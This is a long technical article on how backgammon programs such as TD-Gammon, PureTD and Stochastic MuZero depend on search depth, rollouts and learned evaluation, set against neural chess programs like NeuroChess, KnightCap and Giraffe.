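The main objection is that rollouts may be biased. A rollout is only as good as the program that plays the games, and if that program learned in the same way as TD-Gammon, the two probably share some mistakes. The rollout would then rate TD-Gammon's errors as good plays and penalize a person who had played correctly. People also sometimes choose a technically inferior play because they expect a particular opponent to respond badly, and a rollout counts that as an error.

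Bower tried to estimate this bias using Snowie, a commercial program that had become the accepted authority. In Snowie's analysis of 81 matches, Jellyfish, searching three plies, lost about 1.5 thousandths of a point per move. Seventeen leading human players, with at least five analysed matches each, averaged 3.9 thousandths. Bower guessed that Snowie's bias toward programs like itself accounted for only about 0.5 of the 2.4 difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the matches and the methods of analysis differed, and Jellyfish wasn't TD-Gammon. Still, the result makes it plausible that a self-taught network with a three-ply search was better than the best people by the end of the 1990s.

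The versions of the early 1990s searched only one or two plies, and "close to the best" is the safer description of their play. Robertie estimated that version 1.0 was 0.20 to 0.25 points per game worse than world-class players, which was still good enough for a decent chance of winning a regional tournament. He and Woolsey thought version 2.1 was clearly stronger, but it had five times as much training as well as a second ply of search, so the improvement can't be credited to search alone.

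### Openings and endgames

TD-Gammon's evaluations changed how people played the opening. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to "slot", moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point. The checker is likely to be hit there, but if the opponent misses, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon rated it higher to split the two checkers at the far end of the board by moving one from the 24-point to the 23-point. Even the early network without hand-made features tended to split these checkers straight away.

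In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout in which splitting did better than slotting. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and within three years slotting had almost disappeared. Tournament results are noisy too, so their success only modestly supports the rollout. By 2006 some players had gone back to slotting with a 2-1, which suggests experts may have abandoned it too completely.

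TD-Gammon also chose different moves from experts in the middle of the game. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He used two of the fours to hit a blot and make his 4-point, and the other two to move a pair of checkers from the 11-point to the 7-point, where they would form a better block. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the other two fours to move a pair of checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point, giving up what most players considered the better defensive position. In its rollout, this was better by nearly a tenth of a point, a large margin given that no expert present had questioned Sylvester's move.

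TD-Gammon made most of its errors in simpler positions. Woolsey mentioned positions where a player arranges checkers at home with no opposing checkers in the way, and positions where a player brings the last checkers home past an anchor, a point that the opponent still holds in the player's home area. Such positions offer few sensible plays, and people could beat the network in them because a person can often work out which play leaves a blot on the fewest rolls over the next turn or two. *the neural net backgammon programs*, a web page that draws on Woolsey's findings, describes the same weakness in the other leading networks, so it probably wasn't peculiar to TD-Gammon's training.

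The early network without features had trouble near the end of the game too. It chose the expert's move in about 65% of racing positions, where the two sides have passed each other and can no longer hit. Networks trained only on races did much better. The early network played the opening well and the late race badly, although Tesauro had expected late positions to be the easiest to learn because they are closest to the final result. The number of hidden units and the way the inputs described the board seemed to matter more than the distance to the end.

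Tesauro expected a third ply to remove many of the technical errors. Backgammon books already used three-ply analysis to explain the best move in certain endgames.

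## How much does deeper search improve a backgammon program?

TD-Gammon came close to the best backgammon players while searching one or two plies, but its matches were against people, who also overlook things, so they can't show how much better a program would play if it searched further. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *TDLeaf(λ)*, a paper on combining self-play learning with search, summed up the results as "shallow search is good enough against humans". They suggested that either deeper search gains little in backgammon, or people can't search deeply enough to exploit a program's shallow search. They doubted the first explanation because later versions of TD-Gammon had improved considerably with a third ply.

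They also measured the effect of a second ply with LGammon, a program that Mark Land of the University of California, San Diego had modelled on TD-Gammon. LGammon was a decent player, rated 1600 to 1680 on the FIBS server, where the average was about 1500. The two-ply version beat the one-ply version by 0.25 points per game and chose a different play in 24% of positions. A player makes 25 to 30 plays in a typical game, so the second ply changed six or seven of them, and each change gained about 0.04 points on average. For comparison, Robertie put the gap between TD-Gammon 1.0 and world-class players at 0.20 to 0.25 points per game.

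A stronger network gained less from deeper search. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin tested TD-Gammon 2.1 on about 800 positions in which they had already rolled out every legal play. At one ply it lost an average of 0.0120 points per play compared with the best play in the rollouts. At two plies it lost 0.00843, or 30% less.

### Playing to the end instead

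Tesauro and Galperin were more interested in rollouts than in full-width search. A full-width search examines every roll and reply for a few plies. A rollout follows one random roll and one reply at each ply until somebody wins, which takes another 25 to 30 plies from the middle of a game. The work of rollouts grows in proportion to the length of the games, while the work of a full-width search multiplies by about 400 with every ply.

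Good candidate plays often differ by only about 0.01 points, so a program must play out 10,000 or more games for each one to tell them apart. Tesauro and Galperin saved time by dropping a play once it was very unlikely to be the best. Choosing one move still took about a million decisions by the underlying player, which they spread over 16 to 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

Full rollouts were practical only with very simple networks, which had no hidden units and had learned from expert examples. Lin-1 took only the raw board position as input. Lin-2 was the same network with random noise added to weaken it, and Lin-3 had a few extra inputs about the chance of being hit. The table gives their results against TD-Gammon 2.1 at one ply.

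| Network | Playing directly, points per game | Choosing moves by rollout, points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-1 | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| Lin-2 | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| Lin-3 | −0.32 | +0.04 |

The rollout results have a standard error of about 0.02, so the first two players were about as strong as TD-Gammon at one ply and the third was probably a little stronger. Lin-2 by itself played like a beginner. A weak player can produce a useful rollout because it plays both sides, and many of its mistakes hurt both sides about equally after every candidate play.

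The simple networks also help to translate errors on the test positions into points per game. Lin-1 lost 0.028 points more per play than TD-Gammon on the 800 positions and 0.52 points more per game, which is about 19 times as much. Lin-3 gives the same ratio. At that rate, the second ply was worth about 0.07 points per game to TD-Gammon, compared with 0.25 for LGammon. (Lin-2 has a lower ratio, which would make the gain about 0.04.)

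TD-Gammon's own network was at least 100 times slower than these, too slow for full rollouts during a game. Tesauro and Galperin stopped its rollouts after seven steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. This shortens each trial and also reduces the number of trials needed, because the estimates vary much less than final results do. TD-Gammon's loss fell from 0.0120 to 0.00269 points per play, at 18 seconds per move on 32 processors. A more thorough version reduced it to 0.00181. The rollouts used to grade these plays came from the same network, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

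Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the world's best players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per play on this test. By that estimate, TD-Gammon was still clearly worse than the best people at two plies, but better than them with truncated rollouts. Rollouts of its 40 games against Robertie suggest otherwise for two plies, because they showed that TD-Gammon lost less through bad moves than he did. They are better evidence because Robertie actually played those moves, while nobody tested the best players on the 800 positions.

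### Why averaging over the dice helps

Searching a second ply would help even if the network were equally accurate everywhere, because it replaces one estimate with an average of 21, one for each distinct dice roll. The blog post *multiple plies* (2012) gives another common explanation, that a network becomes more accurate as the end of the game approaches. This can't fully explain the benefit, since Tesauro's early network played the opening well and the late race badly.

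Suppose that the network's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of e, and that the errors for different positions are independent. In a two-ply search, each of the 15 non-double rolls has a weight of 2/36 and each of the six doubles has a weight of 1/36. The standard deviation of the average is then

e × √(15 × (2/36)² + 6 × (1/36)²) = 0.23e.

About 23% of the original error remains. A third ply averages over pairs of rolls and would leave about 5%.

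In practice, the errors in the 21 positions are correlated, because the positions all come from the same position one turn earlier and tend to contain the same blockade or stranded checkers. If the network overrates that blockade, it overrates it in all 21, and averaging doesn't reduce that error. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all 21 positions, √(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.051), or about 72%, of the original error remains. TD-Gammon's second ply removed only 30% of its losses, so much of its error was probably shared.

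When a program compares candidate plays, errors shared by all of them cancel out, as TD-Gammon's mostly did at one ply. Such errors matter much more when a player decides whether to double or to accept a double, because these decisions depend on the actual value of the position. According to the GNU Backgammon manual, truncated rollouts are likewise better for comparing two plays than for deciding whether to accept a double.

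### The third, fourth and fifth plies

Later researchers tested deeper search with better networks. In "\*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon", Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer used improved pruning to make a full-width search of three plies practical under tournament conditions. The previous limit was two. They concluded that good checker play doesn't require deep search when the program has a sophisticated evaluation function.

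Backgammon programs do keep improving as they search deeper. Michael Depreli ran a series of large comparisons in which several programs analysed the same 500 games. Whenever the programs disagreed, volunteers rolled out the position to find which was right. These are the results of the 2012 study, as published by eXtreme Gammon's developer, given as performance ratings (PR), where lower is better.

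| Search | GNU Backgammon 1.00 | eXtreme Gammon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 plies | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 4 plies | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 5 plies | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Truncated rollout (XGRoller+) | – | 0.18 |
| Stronger truncated rollout (XGRoller++) | – | 0.11 |

Each extra ply removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the remaining errors. Truncated rollouts did better than five plies. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?*, a summary of Depreli's studies, reports that they can also give more accuracy for the time spent. eXtreme Gammon 2 supplied the rollouts in this study, which may have favoured it over GNU Backgammon, but that shouldn't much affect comparisons between depths of the same program.

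In the 2010 study, an extra ply made one program, GNU Backgammon, worse. Its total losses over the 500 games rose from 42.4 points at three plies to 47.1 at four. Its checker play improved as expected, with losses falling from 33.2 points to 29.3. But its losses from doubling too early rose from 1.7 points to 10.3, and those from wrongly refusing doubles from 0.5 to 5.9.

The likely reason is that adding a ply changes whose turn it is at the end of the search. If a network slightly overrates the player about to roll, the bias favours one side at three plies and the other at four. This hardly affects the choice of play, but it can change the decision to double. The 2012 figures for eXtreme Gammon fit this explanation. It lost 1.2 points by missing doubles at three plies, 0.4 at four and 1.0 at five, and it lost 1.0, 1.2 and 0.4 by doubling wrongly. So it doubled more readily at four plies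 than at three or five. GNU Backgammon 1.00 shows the same alternation, but with the newer version and better rollouts, the fourth ply no longer made it worse overall.

### Stochastic MuZero

All these programs use the rules of backgammon to work out which positions each roll can lead to. MuZero, a DeepMind program descended from AlphaZero, instead learns a model of the game and searches with it. The original version assumed that each move has a single outcome, so it couldn't represent dice. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduces an extended version, Stochastic MuZero, which can.

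The new program splits each turn into two steps. It first predicts the position after a play but before the next roll, then the possible chance outcomes and their probabilities. Its Monte Carlo tree search alternates between nodes where it chooses a promising play and nodes where it draws a random outcome. The researchers found that the trained backgammon model had learned 21 different outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. The model trained on Go, which has no chance element, had learned only one.

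Stochastic MuZero played steadily better as the researchers gave it more simulations per move, and with enough of them it beat GNU Backgammon's Grandmaster setting, which searches four plies. Schrittwieser estimates that this setting examines several million positions per move, far more than Stochastic MuZero did. But a large network can take much longer to evaluate a position than a small one. The study didn't account for running time, as Strehl points out, so it doesn't show whether the extra search was worth the computation. It also left out the doubling cube in money games.

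### PureTD

Strehl built PureTD to test how well a network can play backgammon at one ply when it is trained much like TD-Gammon but on modern hardware. The network has four hidden layers of 512, 512, 256 and 256 units and about 563,000 weights, more than 20 times as many as TD-Gammon 1.0. Its inputs are Tesauro's description of the raw board plus four numbers about the doubling cube, with no expert features. Each hidden unit outputs zero if its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise, which is a simpler function than the one TD-Gammon uses.

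Training starts with a network of 80 hidden units, which Strehl enlarged in stages while keeping what it had learned. In each round the current network plays 1,000 games against itself, and the program then adjusts the weights using all the positions from those games. At first it uses TD-Gammon's method with λ = 0, correcting the estimate for each position toward the value of the best play after the roll that actually came up. Once progress stalls, it switches to a target that considers every roll d:

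target = Σ p(d) × (value of the best play after roll d).

The program would compute this same average if it searched one ply deeper, but here it uses the average to train the network, not to choose a move. Averaging over all rolls removes the luck of the roll from the correction. Strehl tested how much that matters by training several copies of a cubeless version from the same intermediate stage, when it was losing to the finished network by 28 mEq (0.028 points) per game. The copy that averaged over all rolls caught up within 65 million games, while the best copy that used single rolls gained only 2 mEq in 358 million games.

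The full training procedure takes about 250 million games, or 70 hours on one workstation. The network also learns when to double, which it treats as another move. Most developers train their programs without the doubling cube and add a doubling formula afterwards, as Tesauro did. When Strehl played PureTD against a network of the same size that used such a formula, PureTD won by 14.6 mEq per game.

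The next table compares PureTD with GNU Backgammon and Open Sage, two programs that Strehl considered the strongest open-source opponents available in July 2026. Each figure is a PR from 1,000 games that the program played against itself.

| Depth | PureTD | GNU Backgammon | Open Sage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 0.80 | 2.21 | 2.11 |
| 2 plies | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 3 plies | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

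Searching a second ply halved PureTD's error rate, and a third ply cut the remaining error by a bit over a quarter. GNU Backgammon started with a much higher error rate and gained more from each added ply. PureTD's lead over Open Sage fell from 1.31 at one ply to 0.11 at three, so deeper search largely made up for Open Sage's weaker networks.

### The human scale

According to the U.S. Backgammon Federation's page *Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB)*, a player needs a PR of 6.5 or less to become a Master, 4 or less for Grand Master and 2.5 or less for Super Grand Master. Only two living players are Super Grand Masters. At one ply, PureTD's PR of 0.80 is less than a third of the Super Grand Master limit and well below 2, the rough threshold for superhuman play. GNU Backgammon's PR at one ply is slightly above 2 but would still meet the numerical standard for Super Grand Master.

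The human and computer figures are measured somewhat differently. People earn their titles in live tournament matches with a clock, as BMAB explains, while Strehl's programs played money games. ANZBGF's *What is the BMAB?* states that the official analysis uses eXtreme Gammon's World Class setting, whereas Strehl used the stronger XG++. These differences could easily matter for GNU Backgammon's 2.21, which is close to both title thresholds, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.80 and 2.5.

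### Playing one ply against three

Strehl also ran millions of games of one-ply PureTD against the other two programs. The speeds in the table are for choosing checker plays on one core of a recent desktop processor.

| Opponent | PureTD's result at one ply (mEq per game) | Opponent's plays chosen per second |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, 1 ply | +85.2 | 41,600 |
| GNU Backgammon, 2 plies | +27.2 | 1,440 |
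| GNU Backgammon, 3 plies | −20.7 | 75 |
| Open Sage, 1 ply | +79.5 | 20,300 |
| Open Sage, 2 plies | +23.8 | 52 |

PureTD was stronger than GNU Backgammon at two plies and nearly four times as fast, choosing 5,640 plays per second. GNU Backgammon had to search three plies to beat PureTD, and it then took 75 times as long per play. Open Sage's two-ply search here is full-width. A pruned version chooses the same play 98% of the time and runs at about 1,200 plays per second.

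The differences between rows show how much each extra ply of search improved GNU Backgammon. The second ply gained 58 mEq per game, and the third gained another 48. Without the doubling cube, the second ply gained 34 mEq, or 0.034 points. This is the fairest figure to compare with the 0.25 points for LGammon and roughly 0.07 for TD-Gammon, because their tests also seem to have left out the cube.

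Differences this small are not noticeable in ordinary play. Individual results in these games have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a player would need around 80,000 games to be reasonably sure that GNU Backgammon at three plies was better than PureTD at one. Strehl needed even more because the stakes in a few games became enormous. In roughly two games per million, the programs reached a complicated back game, in which one side holds points deep in the opponent's home area and waits for a late hit. Neither program evaluated the position correctly, and both kept doubling. One game against GNU Backgammon at two plies ended with a stake of more than 130 million points. Strehl capped every result at 128 points to keep such games from swamping the rest.

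Adding a second ply slows PureTD from 5,640 plays per second to about 64, even though it searches only the five or six best candidates. GNU Backgammon runs at a similar speed at three plies but has a higher PR, 0.51 against PureTD's 0.40. Anthropic's Claude models designed and wrote a faster version of the evaluation code, which raises PureTD's two-ply speed to 475 plays per second.

Making the network bigger improved the program with much less extra computing time than searching a second ply. At one ply, a version with about 1.07 million weights beat the standard one by 16 mEq per game and took 1.8 times as long per play. Searching the second ply took almost 90 times as long.

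### How far to trust the error rate

A PR measures how closely a program agrees with eXtreme Gammon, whose XG++ setting uses truncated rollouts. *Engine Analysis*, from Backgammon Galaxy, a company that runs a backgammon site, points out that when a program is about as strong as the rollouts that grade it, uncertainty in the rollouts makes the program's true accuracy hard to determine.

In Depreli's studies, a program's measured loss depended partly on the rollouts used to grade it. In 2010 the volunteers used rollouts by GNU Backgammon, and eXtreme Gammon 1 at its strongest setting lost 16.4 points over the 500 games. When they graded the same program with stronger rollouts in 2012, its measured loss fell by nearly a fifth, to 13.3 points, although its play had not changed.

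The games against GNU Backgammon are an independent check on Strehl's figures. At one ply, PureTD's PR was 1.41 lower than one-ply GNU Backgammon's, and it won by 85.2 mEq per game. Against two-ply GNU Backgammon, its PR was 0.45 lower and it won by 27.2 mEq. Both results work out to about 60 mEq per point of PR. At three plies, GNU Backgammon had the lower PR by 0.29 and won by 20.7 mEq, or about 71 per point, a difference within the margin of error. These ratios would probably not agree so well if XG++ were strongly biased toward one of the two programs.

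By the same ratio, a Super Grand Master with a PR of 2.5 should lose about 0.10 points per game to PureTD at one ply and about 0.13 at three plies, so the program has most of its advantage before it searches any replies. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences in how people and programs are scored, and because a person might steer the game toward positions that PureTD plays badly.

PureTD's own scores at two and three plies have no such check, because Strehl used XG++ to grade its plays. At a PR of 0.29, the program loses less than 0.0006 points per decision, and some of that measured loss may come from errors in XG++. In Strehl's example, Black must enter a checker from the bar with a roll of 5-2. The larger PureTD networks, searching three and four plies, give a slightly higher score to a risky play that also hits a blot. XG++ and eXtreme Gammon's rollouts rate the hit as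 a blunder that loses at least 0.2 points. A GNU Backgammon rollout also rates not hitting as better, but only by a small margin, and PureTD's own rollouts rate hitting as better by about 0.1 points.

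## Why does backgammon need less search than chess?

Deep search requires too much computation in backgammon, but programs mostly don't need it to beat people. The amount of computation doesn't explain why they can do without it, because deep full-width search also required too much in Go, and Go programs stayed weak until programmers found another way to search.

### What each ply costs

The table compares how much search each ply requires in the two games without pruning. The chess figures are based on 35 moves per ply. The backgammon figures are based on 20 plays at the first ply and 420 combinations of roll and play at each later one.

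| Plies | Backgammon positions | Chess positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 8,400 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 3.5 million | 43,000 |
| 4 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 million |
| 5 | 622 billion | 53 million |
| 6 | 261 trillion | 1.8 billion |
| 7 | 110 quadrillion | 64 billion |

Deep Blue could score 22.7 billion chess positions in three minutes. If its chips had scored backgammon positions equally fast, that would have been about 15 times as many as it needed to search four plies, but less than 4% of the positions in the fifth.

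The exact number of plays per roll has little effect on how deep the search can go. The article *Backgammon AI* gives about 17 in positions from actual games and about 40 in the average board position. With 17, the three-ply count falls to 2.2 million, and Deep Blue's budget still runs out during the fifth ply. With 40, the count rises to 28 million, and the budget runs out just before the end of the fourth.

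Without pruning, Deep Blue's search budget would take a chess program only between six and seven plies deep, so the gap in depth between chess and backgammon would be small. Alpha-beta pruning makes the gap large because it works much less well with dice. Even under the optimistic assumption that a perfectly ordered backgammon search needs only one reply per roll at the opponent's turns, the same budget would reach between five and six plies, compared with more than 13 in chess.

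### Dice make tactics less decisive

Tesauro argued that dice make the value of a position easier to learn. With perfect play on both sides, a chess position is a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one piece by one square can change the result. In backgammon, the true value of a position is an average over future rolls, so a small change in the position usually changes its value only slightly.

The example of a blot shows both how well this works and where it fails. Suppose a play leaves a blot and is worth −0.50 points if the opponent hits it and +0.30 otherwise. The table gives the play's value for different distances between the blot and a single opposing checker, with no points blocking the way.

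| Distance | Rolls that hit, out of 36 | Value of the play |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 15 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 17 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 6 | +0.17 |
| 8 | 6 | +0.17 |

Most steps change the value by 0.05 or less. The step from six to seven points away changes it by 0.24, because the opponent can no longer hit with a single die. If there were no dice and the opponent could choose to hit anything within six points, the same step would change the value by 0.80.

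Dice also reduce the value of long combinations. A sequence that requires a particular non-double roll on each of three turns comes up once in 5,832 tries (18³), so even if it gains two points, it adds only 0.0003 points to the value of the play that prepares it. A chess combination of the same length that wins a queen is worth the full queen, because the player chooses each move and the opponent can't prevent it. A chess program that stops searching one ply too early can therefore be completely wrong about a position, while a backgammon program that does the same usually makes only a small error in estimating the position's average value.

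A chess program can learn the average result between imperfect players instead of the result of perfect play. This average can lie anywhere between a loss and a win, but it still changes abruptly when a player can win a queen in two moves, because even an imperfect player usually does so.

If search is unnecessary because values are smooth, networks should play worst where values are least smooth. This fits Woolsey's finding that TD-Gammon was weakest in technical positions, where people calculate the chance of leaving a shot. According to *the neural net backgammon programs*, values in these positions may vary less smoothly with the network's inputs, as in most chess positions. Mistakes in these positions usually matter little in backgammon, because the plausible plays are close in value. Nobody has tested the link between smoothness and search by changing the amount of luck in backgammon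 and retraining the network. The closest evidence comes from the Scrabble program Maven, for which one ply was enough on ordinary moves while players were still drawing tiles, but not afterward.

### When errors cancel

The errors in TD-Gammon's estimates mostly cancelled out when it compared plays. Suppose play A is really worth +0.10 and play B +0.08. Both keep the same blockade, which the network overrates by 0.12. The network also makes a separate error on each play, −0.005 for A and +0.005 for B. It therefore estimates A at +0.215 and B at +0.205. Both estimates are far too high, but the network still ranks A above B.

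The two errors have to be very similar for this to work. If the error for each play has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of

0.10 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

For normally distributed errors, this gives the following chances of choosing the wrong play.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of choosing B |
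|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 8% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the program is wrong a third of the time. TD-Gammon's correlations were probably high, since version 2.1 lost an average of only 0.012 points per play at one ply.

Tesauro explained the correlation between the network's errors by the similarity of the candidate positions. Each differs only slightly from the position before the move, and the network gives similar positions similar scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because chess moves also produce similar positions. For example, one king move may be safe while another allows a knight to fork the king and queen, attacking both at once. If the network's scores don't reflect the fork, both moves get about the same score. The error is then small for the safe move and enormous for the other, so the two errors don't cancel when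 the moves are compared. Errors cancel only when similar positions have similar true values, as they do in backgammon, largely because of the dice.

### Do people search any deeper?

A program only has to search deeply enough to beat its opponents. In *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) suggest that people don't look far ahead in backgammon. They knew of no psychological studies on the question, but the arithmetic supports their suggestion. A player who considers a single play, one reply to each of the 21 possible rolls, and one answer to each roll after that has to consider 463 positions to look three plies ahead. The Swiss chess masters in Gobet's experiment considered 58 positions in up to half an hour.

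But those masters also looked only about five plies ahead on average, so people search little in chess too. Still, a chess player can sometimes follow one forcing line a long way and be fairly sure that the opponent has no alternative. A backgammon player can't do this for more than a turn or two, because the next roll will usually lead to a different position from the one they planned for. A program that searches only a few plies is therefore much less likely to be out-calculated by a human in backgammon than in chess.

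People's limited ability to calculate ahead probably mattered most for the early programs. LGammon gained 0.25 points per game from a second ply, so an opponent who could reliably calculate that ply would have had plenty of mistakes to exploit. PureTD depends much less on this limit. At one ply it loses only about 0.0016 points per decision by eXtreme Gammon's analysis, which doesn't depend on how well people play.

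### How far a simple formula gets

Tesauro noticed that a linear formula can express all the simple ideas that TD-Gammon's network learned first, such as hitting blots. The formula gives each feature a fixed value and adds up the values, so it can't account for features whose value changes during the game. For example, holding the 7-point is useful early on, when it blocks the opponent and gives the player's other checkers a place to land, but it becomes a liability once those checkers are home.

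Even so, the linear formula the network learned first played better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro expected that in chess, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it, a formula based on the raw board would do much worse and might not even reach beginner level.

A simple linear formula was a good starting point, but it doesn't explain how backgammon programs reached the top. The linear network Lin-1 lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon when both searched one ply, so TD-Gammon's network had to learn a lot beyond a linear formula.

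### Learning backgammon by random mutation

If a useful evaluation is so easy to find, a much cruder learning method might find one too. Pollack and Blair (1998) tested this in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, using a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights that all started at zero. Their program added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger. The two then played pairs of games with the same dice and the order of play reversed, so that lucky rolls would partly cancel out.

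At first a challenger had to win three games out of four. Later it had to win five out of six, and finally seven out of eight. Replacing the champion with every winner would have let lucky challengers ruin a good network. Instead, the program moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way toward the challenger's:

new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger.

The program did not predict results and had no method for identifying which move had won a game. After 100,000 generations, its network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best result was about 45%. The method was sensitive to its settings. When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times with the original schedule, only one network became competitive. All ten became competitive when the program made the test stricter only after challengers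 had begun to win more than 15% of the time.

Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but wasn't essential, and they credited the program's success mostly to self-play and to backgammon itself. Self-play supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage of training. In their tests, it worked better than training against a fixed opponent, weak or strong.

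They thought backgammon helped because the game stays undecided for a long time. They took positions from their network's games and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice. While the two sides could still hit or block each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%. A player can therefore make an early mistake and still learn something from the rest of the game, whereas in Monopoly an early advantage tends to keep growing. They expected stronger players to reverse the course of a game less often. They didn't measure other games for comparison.

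Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* that Pollack and Blair's network was much weaker than his early ones. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval in 10,000 games each.

| Network | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| Pollack and Blair, 20 hidden units | 40–45% |
| Tesauro, 10 hidden units | 50.7% |
| Tesauro, 20 hidden units | 55.7% |
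| Tesauro, 40 hidden units | 60.2% |

Tesauro estimated that the two networks with 20 hidden units differed by 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that random mutation had found only a linear formula. Pubeval uses linear formulas, one for races and one for everything else, and the mutated networks couldn't even match it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best network won 41% of its games. When it stopped improving, its weights were still so small that its hidden units did little more than add up their inputs.

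Tesauro's figures contradict the claim that the two methods reached similar levels. They also support part of Pollack and Blair's case, because random mutation still found a one-ply player that won two games in five against a decent program. A usable one-ply evaluation is therefore easy to find in backgammon, although reaching world-class play requires a better learning method.

### Are dice necessary for self-play?

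Dice also add variety to the training games. Tesauro warned that a program learning a game without chance could keep playing the same few kinds of games against itself and learn a terrible strategy, because it would never play a game that exposed the strategy's flaws. Two random players might repeat the same moves forever unless the rules prevented it. In backgammon, the dice and the forward movement of the checkers ensure that every game eventually ends.

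Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver's chess program, KnightCap, seemed to confirm the problem. After 600 games against itself, it scored only 11% against a version that had learned from opponents on an internet chess server. In the doctoral thesis *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, Smith (1999) attributed this result to the lack of randomness in KnightCap's self-play. Smith's own chess program chose its training moves partly at random and learned the relative values of the pieces without expert games. In matches, these values did at least as well as those in elementary chess books.

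Dice made training easier by adding variety, but a programmer can add variety in other ways. Smith's program still searched several plies ahead when it played. Variety helps explain why TD-Gammon could teach itself, but not why it could then play well with so little search.

### Trying the same method in chess

The most direct test was to train a chess program the way that had worked for backgammon. Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes NeuroChess, which learned from the results of games with a neural network and temporal differences. The network's input was 175 features supplied by Hans Berliner, who wrote BKG. Thrun used these instead of the raw board because a small change on the board can make a huge difference to a position's value.

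The fork that keeps errors from cancelling also slows learning. A network trained only on game results needs many examples of forks to learn that the positions of the knight, king and queen matter and the number of weak pawns doesn't. Thrun tried to speed up learning with a second network, trained on 120,000 expert games to predict the position two plies later. The program used it to estimate which features of a position would affect the next evaluation.

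NeuroChess used the search from GNU-Chess, a public program, and played against it. With both programs limited to two plies, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games, or 13%. It improved as it trained and won about a quarter of the last 400. But when GNU-Chess searched four plies and NeuroChess still searched two, nearly all the gain from training disappeared, and NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400 games.

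Even the match at equal depth overstated NeuroChess's strength, because its network took about 100 times as long as a good linear formula to evaluate a position. If each ply multiplies the work by six, NeuroChess would search about two and a half plies less deeply in a timed game. Training on grandmaster games also led it to make some bad moves. Grandmasters usually bring the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so central queens were common in winning games. NeuroChess learned to value a central queen regardless of whether it was safe, and brought its queen out in the first few moves.

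KnightCap made search part of the learning method. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses the positions on the board, which in chess may be in the middle of an exchange. KnightCap's method, TDLeaf(λ), instead uses the position at the end of the best line the search finds. The evaluation of that final position is also the search's score for the current position. If the score falls from +0.2 on one move to −0.3 on the next, the program adjusts its weights to lower the score of the earlier line's final position.

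KnightCap started with the usual values for the pieces and zero for everything else. Its rating on the internet server was already 1650, about the level of an ordinary club player, because its search prevented short-term tactical mistakes. Its rating rose to 2150 in three days and 308 games. A version that learned from the positions on the board instead of those at the end of the search gained only 200 points in about as many games.

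In backgammon, searching during training made no such difference. Baxter and colleagues took LGammon's finished network, which had learned at one ply, and trained it for another 50,000 games with a two-ply version of TDLeaf(λ). They found no consistent improvement. Each test had 1,600 games, enough to detect a gain as large as KnightCap's but not a small one.

KnightCap eventually used 5,872 evaluation weights and easily beat Crafty, a leading public program, when Crafty was limited to the same search depth. In normal games, faster programs that searched deeper "routinely" crushed it. KnightCap ran about ten times slower than Crafty, so it searched between one and two plies less deeply in the same time, if each ply multiplies the work by three to six. Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluation could make up for the lost depth, because it would have to predict tactics without searching.

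By 2015, faster computers and better training methods had made neural networks much more practical. For the master's thesis *Giraffe*, Lai (2015) trained a network for 72 hours with a version of TDLeaf(λ). Lai chose the inputs so that a position's value would change as smoothly as possible with them. A common way to describe a chess position gives every square a separate input for each type of piece, so moving a bishop one square changes the inputs as much as moving it across the board. Giraffe's network instead received the coordinates of each piece, along with other information such as the weakest attacker and defender of every square.

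Lai tested the network's positional judgement on 1,500 positions chosen to have no deep tactics. During training, Giraffe's score rose from about 6,000 to 9,500 out of 15,000, which was comparable to the best programs of the time. But in full games it played at about the level of an International Master, around 2400, while the best programs were rated above 3200. The rating scales don't match exactly, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Giraffe was slower than the best programs and deliberately left out their most aggressive pruning, so good judgement in quiet positions wasn't enough to match them.

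Lai also trained a second network to predict the best move without looking ahead. Its first choice matched the move Giraffe's search chose 46% of the time, but only 28% of the time when the best move wasn't a winning capture. In backgammon, LGammon's one-ply choice matched its two-ply choice 76% of the time. The comparison is rough because Giraffe searched much deeper than one extra ply, but it suggests that search changed the move more often in chess.

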